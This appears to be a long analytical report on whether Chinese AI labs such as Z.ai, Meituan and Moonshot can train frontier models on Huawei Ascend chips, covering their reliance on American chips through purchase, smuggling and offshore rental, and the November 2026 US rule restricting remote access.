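Engineers can fix many of these problems by hand. An Ascend chip has one unit for multiplying matrices and a relatively weak one for most other arithmetic, so small operations can leave the matrix unit idle. When Z.ai adapted GLM-5 for inference, it combined 13 small operations into a single "super operator". *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which post-trained DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascends, built an AI agent to speed up the slowest pieces of code. A lab using Nvidia chips would find more of this work already done.

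### What Huawei's linked systems can do

An ordinary AI server has eight chips, and data moves more slowly between servers than within one. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 puts all its chips on one fast network, so software can treat them almost as one machine. The system is large enough to hold a model like DeepSeek V4, with its experts spread across the chips.

Besides using a lot of electricity, the design needs more cables and floor space for the same work. The communication problem also remains for large training runs, because a run on 50,000 chips would need about 130 of these systems, connected by slower links.

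Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that, in practice, Nvidia's GB300 does three to five times as much inference as an Ascend 950DT. By their estimate, the two chips use about the same energy per generated token, though the older Ascend 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. In training, they estimate that the GB300 produces eight to ten times as much useful output as either Ascend chip.

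The training estimate may overstate Nvidia's advantage over Huawei. Its figures imply that each GB300 performs about 1,100 trillion useful operations per second. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of only 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's B300, or about 470 trillion useful operations per second. If that is typical, Nvidia's advantage in training is closer to four to one. However, Beam is only one model, and leading labs may achieve much higher utilization.

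Utilization matters for a gigawatt site because H100-equivalents don't account for it. A full site with 475,000 Ascend 910Cs would train about as fast as 50,000 to 60,000 GB300s on the pessimistic estimate, or 110,000 to 140,000 using Beam's utilization. SpaceX already has about 110,000 Blackwell chips in one of the clusters at Colossus 2. Z.ai would also have to run one job on all 475,000 chips, and the largest known run on Chinese chips that a developer has confirmed used a little over 50,000.

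### Models trained from scratch

The table lists the main claims about pretraining.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Reported chips | Utilization | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 718 billion (39 billion) | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% | Huawei's technical paper |
| GLM-5 base (January 2026) | 744 billion (40 billion) | 100,000 Ascend 910Bs | Unknown | Press reports |
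| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | Over 50,000, maker unnamed | Unknown | Meituan's statements |
| Xing4.1-Preview (December 2026) | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Unknown | Chinese media reports |

Huawei has published the most technical detail. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), its engineers explain that Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and network bandwidth. They simulated many designs and chose a model with wide layers. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples its arithmetic but only doubles the data passed along for each token, so the chips spend less time idle. In *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei reported that similar techniques raised a smaller model's utilization by 35% in relative terms, which would take a run from 20% to 27%.

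A utilization of 30% is respectable, and higher than Beam's, but the chip is slow, so its actual throughput is still low. Huawei also sells the chips and had its own experts available to tune the model, so an ordinary customer might not do as well.

The most impressive example is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and local-services company, released on June 30, 2026. Meituan says it trained the model from scratch (The Standard, *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*). Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model yet trained entirely on Chinese-made chips.

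LongCat's training took much less computing than its 1.6 trillion parameters suggest, because only 48 billion of them are active on average. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put the training, on 35 trillion tokens, at about 10²⁵ operations. They estimate that 50,000 chips could have done this in about 33 days, assuming Huawei's 30% utilization and some time lost to failures.

Meituan has not named the chipmaker, but it said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham therefore infer that they were 64-gigabyte Ascend 910Bs or something similar. xyzlabs reports in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that others identified the chip as the 910C, partly because of a reference to 64 gigabytes per die. The 910C may fit both clues because it contains two dies. If Meituan counted each die as an accelerator, its 50,000 accelerators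 would be 25,000 910Cs.

Meituan says it finished the run without going back to an earlier version of the model. But it hasn't disclosed how long the run took, how often machines failed or what utilization the cluster reached. Its account is plausible and, if true, shows that training at this scale is possible, but it doesn't show how efficient the cluster was.

LongCat's quality is also in dispute. According to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say third-party tests place it around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and those results deserve more weight.

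China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is smaller but is backed by unusual evidence. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips for three days in late November. A livestream is harder to fake than a press release, though it can't prove what the chips were computing. The article also says that ByteDance confirmed pretraining its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

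### Could the same chips train a frontier model?

No fixed amount of computing makes a model "frontier", since better designs achieve more with the same amount. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham use Moonshot's Kimi K3 as their example, a strong Chinese model that Moonshot trained with Nvidia chips. They assume that K3 was trained on as much text as LongCat and so needed a little over twice as much computing as LongCat did. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to do that much computing, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. They think 50,000 GB300s could do it in about five days.

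The final training run may take a fifth or less of the total computation, because a lab first trains many smaller models to test its ideas. By one estimate, 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for most of a year, could support a program the size of K3's.

Those chips would need only 90 to 180 megawatts of IT power. So even if the site isn't full, Z.ai may have enough chips there to attempt a model like K3. But a lab with 50,000 GB300s could try about ten ideas in the time Z.ai takes to try one, so Z.ai may fall behind even if each of its training runs succeeds.

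### DeepSeek's experience with Ascend

The best-known failed attempt was DeepSeek's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascends for inference.

Huawei's Pangu run suggests that the chips could do the job. DeepSeek was trying to move a mature training system from one set of tools to another, while Huawei designed Pangu for its own hardware from the start. Most Chinese labs have years of code written for Nvidia, so DeepSeek's experience is probably the better guide to how hard it is for them to switch.

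DeepSeek's use of Ascends had grown by 2026. When it released a preview of V4 in April, it said it had optimized the model for Ascends, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on them. Neither account established which stage of training used them. In a meeting whose transcript leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

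Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider Liang's four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for pretraining. They calculate that 16,000 Ascends could handle DeepSeek's existing traffic and much of its post-training. They found no evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Ascends, and they think it still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

The evidence on post-training outside DeepSeek is fairly good. *SLAI T-Rex* describes adjusting all of V4's parameters on a CloudMatrix 384, including extra pretraining on specialized text. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with work on reinforcement learning. Both projects started from a model DeepSeek had already trained.

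There is now little doubt that Chinese chips can handle inference. On December 1 DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve customers on Ascend chips. Chi and Xu report that the system typically began answering within 0.3 seconds, even with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, and that one Ascend could bring in roughly 118 yuan (US$17.60) an hour at off-peak prices.

### What trained GLM-5.2?

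In June 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reported that Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family on about 100,000 Ascend 910Bs with Huawei's MindSpore framework, without Nvidia hardware at any stage. The article described the model as evidence that the export controls had failed. Digital Today also attributed to Z.ai the claim that it used only Ascend chips.

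Neither cites a document in which Z.ai says this. Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, a post about the February release, attributes the same claim to Reuters and adds that Z.ai had not confirmed it. But Reuters had quoted a company statement that Z.ai developed the model using Chinese chips "for inference". The most likely explanation is that someone misread this ambiguous statement and others repeated the mistake.

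Z.ai's technical report supports that reading. Its section on Chinese chips from seven suppliers, including Huawei, covers only inference. The report describes the training methods at length without naming the hardware used.

It also contains two clues about the hardware used for reinforcement learning. Z.ai's engineers tested several versions of an operation that selects the most relevant parts of a text, and found that versions written for CUDA and another tool damaged the model within a few steps. They settled on a standard PyTorch function, which is odd if they were using MindSpore. They also generated the model's practice attempts in FP8, a format that even the newer 910C doesn't support natively. Both details fit Nvidia hardware much better than the Ascend 910B, though they aren't proof, since some Chinese chips can run converted CUDA code. Neither detail shows which chips Z.ai used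 for pretraining.

Z.ai could have trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips, as claimed, but there is no good evidence that it did. GLM-5 needed about two-thirds as much computing as LongCat. On the assumptions used for Meituan, 100,000 Ascend 910Bs could have pretrained it in about 12 days, and 20,000 could have done it in about two months.

GLM-5.2 also isn't evidence of what the new data center can do. National Business Daily's *Zhipu Responds to Doubts That It Only Does Post-Training* (2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told investors in August that the company had finished the GLM-5 base in January and reused it for versions 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. Z.ai therefore completed the compute-intensive part of the work six months before Bloomberg's source described the site as partly running.

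### How the GLM models scored

Regardless of which chips they were trained on, the GLM models were close to the best American models of the time, especially at coding. In February, Z.ai reported that GLM-5 was comparable on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Shen (2026) wrote in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark.

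GLM-5.2 scored 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it scored 81.0, behind GPT-5.5 at 84.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 85.0. The gap was larger on a test of office projects lasting several weeks, where GLM-5.2 was rated 1,266, compared with 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,587 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by late August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. Z.ai measured the model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score at 88.2, according to SemiAnalysis. On Z.ai's private coding test, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of tasks, more than Opus 4.8 (29.5%) but fewer than Fable 5 (39.5%), according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its general knowledge scores were weaker.

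These gains make chips that are good at inference more valuable, since they can do much of the reinforcement learning. Tang said Z.ai had chosen to spend on post-training because it brought larger returns for the data and computing available. But Z.ai told investors that the base model limits how far post-training can go, and that it had begun training a larger one.

### The models after the data center

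The clearest evidence that Z.ai runs a lot of Chinese chips comes from a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which it tested anonymously as Ox Alpha. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Chinese chips served every request. The model processed more than 60 trillion tokens during the test, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), from a Chinese state news site. The same article reports that the model scored 57 on a broad index of AI ability, level with Claude Opus 4.8.

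Z.ai says it now uses on the order of 100,000 Chinese chips for inference. Alderson notes in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that Z.ai named no chipmaker and published no figures for power or speed. If the chips are Ascend 910Cs, they need about 150 megawatts. This makes it more plausible that Z.ai operates a large site, although the chips could be spread across several data centers, and 150 megawatts is still far short of a gigawatt.

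The Next Web wrote that Z.ai's next model would be the real test of the site. GLM-5.3 could only test the site's use for post-training, because its base model was already finished. GLM-5.4 is the first model that could plausibly test its use for pretraining. Z.ai offered GLM-5.4 to subscribers on November 23. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) quotes a member of Z.ai's operations team as saying that the company had spent the previous three months increasing the model's size. Part of the site had reportedly opened before those three months began. When Z.ai released the model, it had not yet published the parameter count or benchmark scores, and its announcement did not identify the chips used for training.

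## How much do Chinese labs still rely on American chips?

American chips probably supplied about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies at the start of 2026, although that share is based on several rough estimates. Even a lab with a large data center full of Chinese chips may still rely on American ones, because it can serve customers with Huawei's Ascend chips while training its best models on Nvidia chips elsewhere.

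### Four routes to American chips

Chinese companies can buy American chips under a US license, keep using chips they bought legally in earlier years, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips in data centers abroad.

**Licensed purchases.** Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, the family that includes the H100 and H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia didn't say how many chips it sold, but at an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. Those chips would provide about as much compute as Huawei's whole Horinger site, and over a third of the compute Huawei produces in an average quarter of 2026. The true number is probably lower, since the sales total may include servers and networking equipment.

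China still has the chips, such as the A800, H800 and H20, that Nvidia sold there lawfully before each tightening of the rules. Their total has to be estimated by subtraction. Feith's figures imply that China owned about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including 660,000 that were smuggled. Chinese chipmakers had produced about 900,000 in the previous two years, if Huawei made 80% of the total as Epoch assumes. That leaves a little over 400,000 H100e of lawfully bought American chips. This estimate could easily be wrong by half, because any error in the other figures carries over to it.

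Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that SemiAnalysis estimates the number of smuggled chips in the hundreds of thousands, which is compatible with the estimate Feith cited.

**Renting abroad.** This is the most uncertain route. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. For the upper figure, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e of American AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't run cloud services left 16 million, and removing the capacity that cloud companies set aside for leading American labs left 11 million. After sorting through the smaller buyers, she concluded that about 9 million were available to rent. The upper figure is a ceiling because it assumes that China rents all of this capacity,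 which is hardly realistic.

The lower figure is the total from deals that journalists have uncovered. King thinks the true number is probably close to it, although a count of known deals will miss any that stayed secret. She also cites an estimate of about 1 million, from a simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | Period |
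|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchases | Up to 80,000 | August to October 2026 |
| Older lawful stock | Just over 400,000 | Held at the end of 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Through 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end | Early 2026 |
| Chinese-made chips, for comparison | 900,000, plus 1.1 million | 2024–2025, plus 2026 |

At the start of 2026, Chinese companies had access to about 1.75 million H100e of computing power from American chips, using the low estimate for rented chips, and 900,000 from Chinese chips. If their access to American chips stayed level, Chinese production would reduce the American share to about half by the end of the year.

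Renting also had a legal advantage over buying, because a company that only rented never took possession of a chip. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) warned clients that they would still face US controls if they moved abroad, built their own data centers there and bought advanced chips. It also noted that US agencies had been investigating a Chinese AI company since January 2025 over Nvidia chips it was suspected of buying through intermediaries in Singapore.

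### Which of these could Z.ai use?

The Entity List closed the first route to Z.ai. The listing restricts new transfers but doesn't require the company to give up chips it bought before January 2025.

Being on the Entity List almost certainly didn't stop Z.ai from renting computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and repeated that position in 2014. On this reading, the owner of a data center in Malaysia exports nothing when a customer in Beijing runs a job there. The Entity List restricts transfers of goods, software and technology, so it didn't prohibit that use either.

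A Chinese cloud company could rent Z.ai its older Nvidia chips but apparently not its newly licensed H200s. The H200 export terms in the Federal Register required the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users and keep out prohibited parties, including organizations on the Entity List.

It is harder to establish whether Z.ai did rent Nvidia chips. Its heavy spending on computing services doesn't show whose chips it used. The best evidence is that the software and number formats Z.ai described using for GLM-5's reinforcement learning fit Nvidia hardware better than Ascends. EconoTimes also reported, without citing a source, that the new US rule could delay GLM-5.5. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) names Z.ai among the labs that the tighter restrictions could slow down, but that judgment is about Chinese labs in general.

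Z.ai therefore probably used some Nvidia chips in 2026, but nobody outside the company knows how many. Even if its data center contains only Chinese chips, Z.ai could have used almost any number of Nvidia chips elsewhere.

### Moonshot's Nvidia chips

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and those chips played a vital part in training K3. The Information reported this in *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, as relayed by the technology writer Michael Parekh in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026).

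The White House had made a similar accusation in July. Michael Kratsios, its science director, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). He said this broke US export rules. Buying the servers without a license would have broken them, but it's less clear that using chips in Thailand did, given the position BIS had held since 2009. It could depend on who owned those chips, since BIS had stated in May that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a license.

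Moonshot's publications are consistent with reliance on American chips but don't prove it. Lü Qian's *Kimi K3 Deployment Breaks Out of Nvidia's Ecosystem* (2026), an article in Yicai, describes the technical report for Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Moonshot ran tests on Nvidia's H200 and on other suppliers' processors, and it measured the speed of one of its main software components on Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had at some point been allowed to sell both the H200 and the H20 in China, but the tests don't show which chips Moonshot used to train the model.

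K3 could have been trained on a small share of the rented chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 GB300s could do the final run in about five days. At that rate, 5,000 could do it in about 50 days. Those 5,000 chips equal 12,500 H100e, or 2% of King's low estimate for offshore renting. Even if the whole research program took five times as much computing as the final run, the same chips could finish it in about eight months. So a few modest contracts abroad can matter more to a lab's best model than a very large number of slower chips at home.

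Moonshot may also have used smuggled chips inside China. Bloomberg obtained financing documents that describe an August 2026 deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, which calls itself a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any relationship with the owner, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had a US license, according to Stan.

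With eight chips to a server, the deal would have covered only 256 chips, or 640 H100e. But the rent was 432 million yuan (US$64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimated was about four and a half times the American rate. If a Chinese lab agreed to pay that much for Blackwells while Huawei was selling every Ascend it could make, Ascends were a poor substitute for Blackwells for at least some of its work.

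### The rule of November 2026

A BIS interim final rule targeting chip rentals took effect on November 19, 2026. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by using "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two separate license requirements, one based on who uses a data center and the other on which country the chips are going to.

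An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of denial.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or at most about 300 B300s. A lab that stayed within it would need more than two years to complete K3's final training run. Operators can't avoid the limit just by splitting the chips among several buildings, because the rule combines data centers that are networked to work as a whole.

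A data center's owner or operator also needs a license if the chips were bought for local customers but the data center later begins providing that much compute to a Chinese company. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for an online shopper, because it considers them less dangerous. That exception may be hard to enforce, since the same chips can be used to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next.

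Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

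Some summaries merge these requirements. Parekh, for instance, describes a license for data centers in the five countries that host chips for Chinese users, which would leave a Chinese lab free to rent in Europe. Moonshot has reportedly looked there, mainly for inference capacity but also for training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Under the actual rule, the results would be as follows:

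| Buyer of the chips | License needed for serving Chinese labs? | License needed for the country? |
|---|---|---|
| A German company renting 5,000 B300s to Moonshot | Yes | No |
| A Malaysian company serving only Malaysian hospitals | No | Yes |
| An American company's Malaysian data center renting 5,000 B300s to Moonshot | Yes | No, if the exporter reports |

Data centers inside the United States are apparently outside both requirements, because selling a chip to an American data center isn't an export.

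### The 90-day period

The rule still controls moving chips rather than renting them out. This makes it hard to apply to data centers that already have their chips and serve Chinese customers, since they may have nothing left to import.

BIS dealt with this by giving them 90 days from the effective date, or until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is stronger for a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips than for an operator content to run its current ones until they wear out. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules.

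In the rule, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of these claims "contestable", and they could worry operators who had relied on BIS's older opinions. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be key issues.

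### Reactions, and Nvidia's halt

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. According to Stan, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Huang returned later in November, but the rule stayed in force.

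Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and said it was still assessing the damage (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Moonshot dropped a planned US$150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, Parekh writes, citing The Information. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training altogether. Experts told AFP they expected China to have less access to chips in the short term and a stronger incentive to develop its own.

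On November 17, a day after BIS filed the rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia also left those products out of its sales forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Kress didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

US policy still allowed H200 sales case by case, while Beijing had been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, according to a New York Times report that Parekh cites. The halt therefore can't be attributed to Washington alone. Whatever its cause, it took away compute that Chinese companies had been buying legally only weeks earlier.

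### Dependence on American models

Chinese labs have also relied on American models through distillation, in which a lab trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026, and Chinese researchers say American models now give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

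In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers reportedly put the American lead at three to six months and estimated that it could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. The estimate is third-hand, coming through The Information and then Parekh. It also predates the new rule and doesn't concern chips, so it isn't a forecast of what the export controls will do. If the estimate is about right, a lab could replace every Nvidia chip it uses and still lose ground without American models to learn from.

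### A better test than before

Until November 2026, a strong new model from Z.ai would have been weak evidence of what its domestic data center could do, because the company could lawfully have pretrained the model on Blackwells in Malaysia and used the Chinese site to serve customers. If BIS enforces the rule and grants few licenses, pretraining on Blackwells abroad will be a much less plausible explanation for models whose training begins after mid-February 2027.

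Chinese labs' reliance on American chips won't disappear. Chinese companies still have more than a million H100 equivalents of older and smuggled American chips in China, many times what a model like K3 requires. Some may also rent chips abroad through a proxy that hides their identity. Z.ai might have trouble getting time on the best Nvidia chips in China if other labs are competing for them, which would push it toward its own site sooner than a richer rival such as Alibaba.

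Models released in the first months of 2027 will be poor tests of how much Chinese labs rely on American chips, since labs will have done much of the work on them before the deadline. The same is true of the larger base model that Z.ai told investors about in August. A later model would be more informative, especially if Z.ai named the chips and published the training run's length, number of failures and utilization. A disappointing model would be harder to interpret, because Chinese labs lost access to rented Blackwells and to American models they could distill within three months of each other.

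## Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Some critics argue that the controls backfired because keeping Nvidia out of China gave Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition, and those customers' money and engineering work improved Huawei's chips. Z.ai looks like a good example, since it is on a US blacklist and has reportedly become a very large buyer of Chinese chips.

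The controls probably shifted demand toward Chinese chips. It is much less clear that they led China to make more or better ones, because other US controls limit its production and Beijing itself now blocks most Nvidia chips.

### How a ban could help Huawei

A new AI chip is hard to sell because little software runs well on it, and programmers have little reason to write software for a chip that few people use. Nvidia got past this problem with CUDA. A ban on Nvidia's chips can get Huawei past it too, because labs with no better option have to buy its Ascend chips and work around their faults. Some of that work also helps later customers, and Huawei uses the revenue to develop new chips.

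Z.ai has done a lot of this work since BIS listed it in January 2025. It adapted GLM-5 to chips from seven Chinese suppliers, bought the compiler company XCore Sigma and moved much of its inference to Chinese hardware. Moonshot, which reportedly had much better access to Nvidia chips, relied on them to train Kimi K3. This contrast fits the argument that the controls backfired, though two companies are a small sample.

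The same could happen to other labs. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July AI conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo expected Moonshot and Alibaba to move inference and post-training to Chinese chips first. He thought they would move major pretraining only if Huawei's new systems proved reliable or the risks of depending on Nvidia became unacceptable. The November 2026 rule on rented chips increased those risks.

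### Who holds this view

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the view that the controls sped up China's chip industry. In August 2025 he said of China's AI companies, "Without us there, they will obviously have their own alternatives", according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. He estimated that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion that year and was growing by about 50% a year. In April 2026 he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

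Huang had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, but it doesn't depend on his motives. His claim that the controls harm Nvidia is weaker. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia forecast $108 billion of revenue for the next quarter with no data center computing sales in China, and said it could not make enough chips to meet demand elsewhere.

Some US officials shared Huang's concern about Huawei. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, backed sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that officials feared a total ban on AI chip sales would boost China's drive to make its own.

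The Chinese technology outlet Zimubang made a stronger version of the argument, according to a summary by Geopolitechs. It argued that once customers have Chinese suppliers and developers have learned Chinese software, Nvidia may be unable to return even if Washington lifts every restriction.

Huawei has also claimed that the restrictions no longer hold it back much. Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, said in August 2025 that Huawei and China's other hardware makers should by then "be able to largely overcome the compute bottlenecks" created by the United States, according to Geopolitechs. He was speaking at a festival where Huawei promoted its cloud services to businesses, and he gave no production figures. Fourteen months later, Huawei's rotating chairman said supply was far short of domestic needs, which is hard to reconcile with Tao's claim.

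### Beijing wanted its own chips before 2022

One reply to the backfire argument is that China would have built up its chip industry anyway. In 2018, within weeks of US sanctions on the telecom company ZTE, Xi Jinping warned senior scientists that semiconductors and other core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", according to Graylin and colleagues. Huawei also had an AI chip, the Ascend 910A, before the United States restricted Nvidia's sales. McGuire notes that TSMC made the chip until 2020, when the first Trump administration cut off Huawei's access to TSMC.

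This shows that the 2022 controls didn't start China's effort. But Xi was responding to an earlier US restriction, on ZTE, so a critic could reasonably say that US policy began to backfire then and that the chip controls made the backfire worse.

Huawei's loss of access to TSMC may have helped Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC grow while reducing the computing power available to Chinese labs. Huawei had to rely on Chinese factories, which gained a large customer and a reason to improve. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that three plants under construction for Huawei would together have more capacity than SMIC had on comparable lines. But if Huawei could have kept using TSMC, it would probably have had better chips and more of them.

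Chinese companies' requests suggest that they think the controls hurt them more than they help. At the Shanghai conference, Alvin Wang Graylin repeatedly heard appeals for removal from US blacklists, and Chinese contacts also wanted access to TSMC. However, these requests mostly reflect the interests of companies that buy or design chips, while SMIC, which competes with TSMC, has little reason to want it back in the market.

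### More customers, but not enough chips

A guaranteed customer helps a chipmaker only if the chipmaker can make more chips. Huawei had sold out of 910Cs by August 2026, and memory was the main limit on its output. An additional order from Z.ai would therefore mostly have taken chips from other buyers.

Customers can still help Huawei in the longer run. High demand supports prices and justifies new factories, and customers' engineers improve Huawei's software whether or not it can make more chips this year. But money can't quickly replace restricted machines or raise the yield of Chinese memory. Geopolitechs similarly says the planned factories' output depends on getting enough lithography machines and American equipment.

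The backfire argument is therefore much stronger against the ban on finished chips than against the controls on memory and machines, since selling machines to SMIC would hardly slow China's chip industry. A government that accepted the argument could sell China finished chips and still restrict the memory and machines needed to make them. The Trump administration tried roughly this with Nvidia's H200.

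### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut. By McGuire's figures, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell in China. Trump excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

Trump thought the H200 sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to one person familiar with the deliberations. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market in order to overwhelm Huawei.

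Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does more computing than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but comparing single systems is misleading about how much computing power China can produce. McGuire calculated that, even on very aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. An exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory had to test a sample of the chips. The exporter could ship China at most half as many units of a product as it had shipped to US customers. Z.ai, one of the customers most dependent on Huawei, gained nothing from the change because it was still on the Entity List.

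Sacks expressed doubts within days of the announcement, saying of the Chinese on December 12, "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He was relying on news reports, but events in 2026 largely supported his claim.

### What Nvidia sold, and what Beijing let in

By May 2026 the US had cleared sales to at least ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

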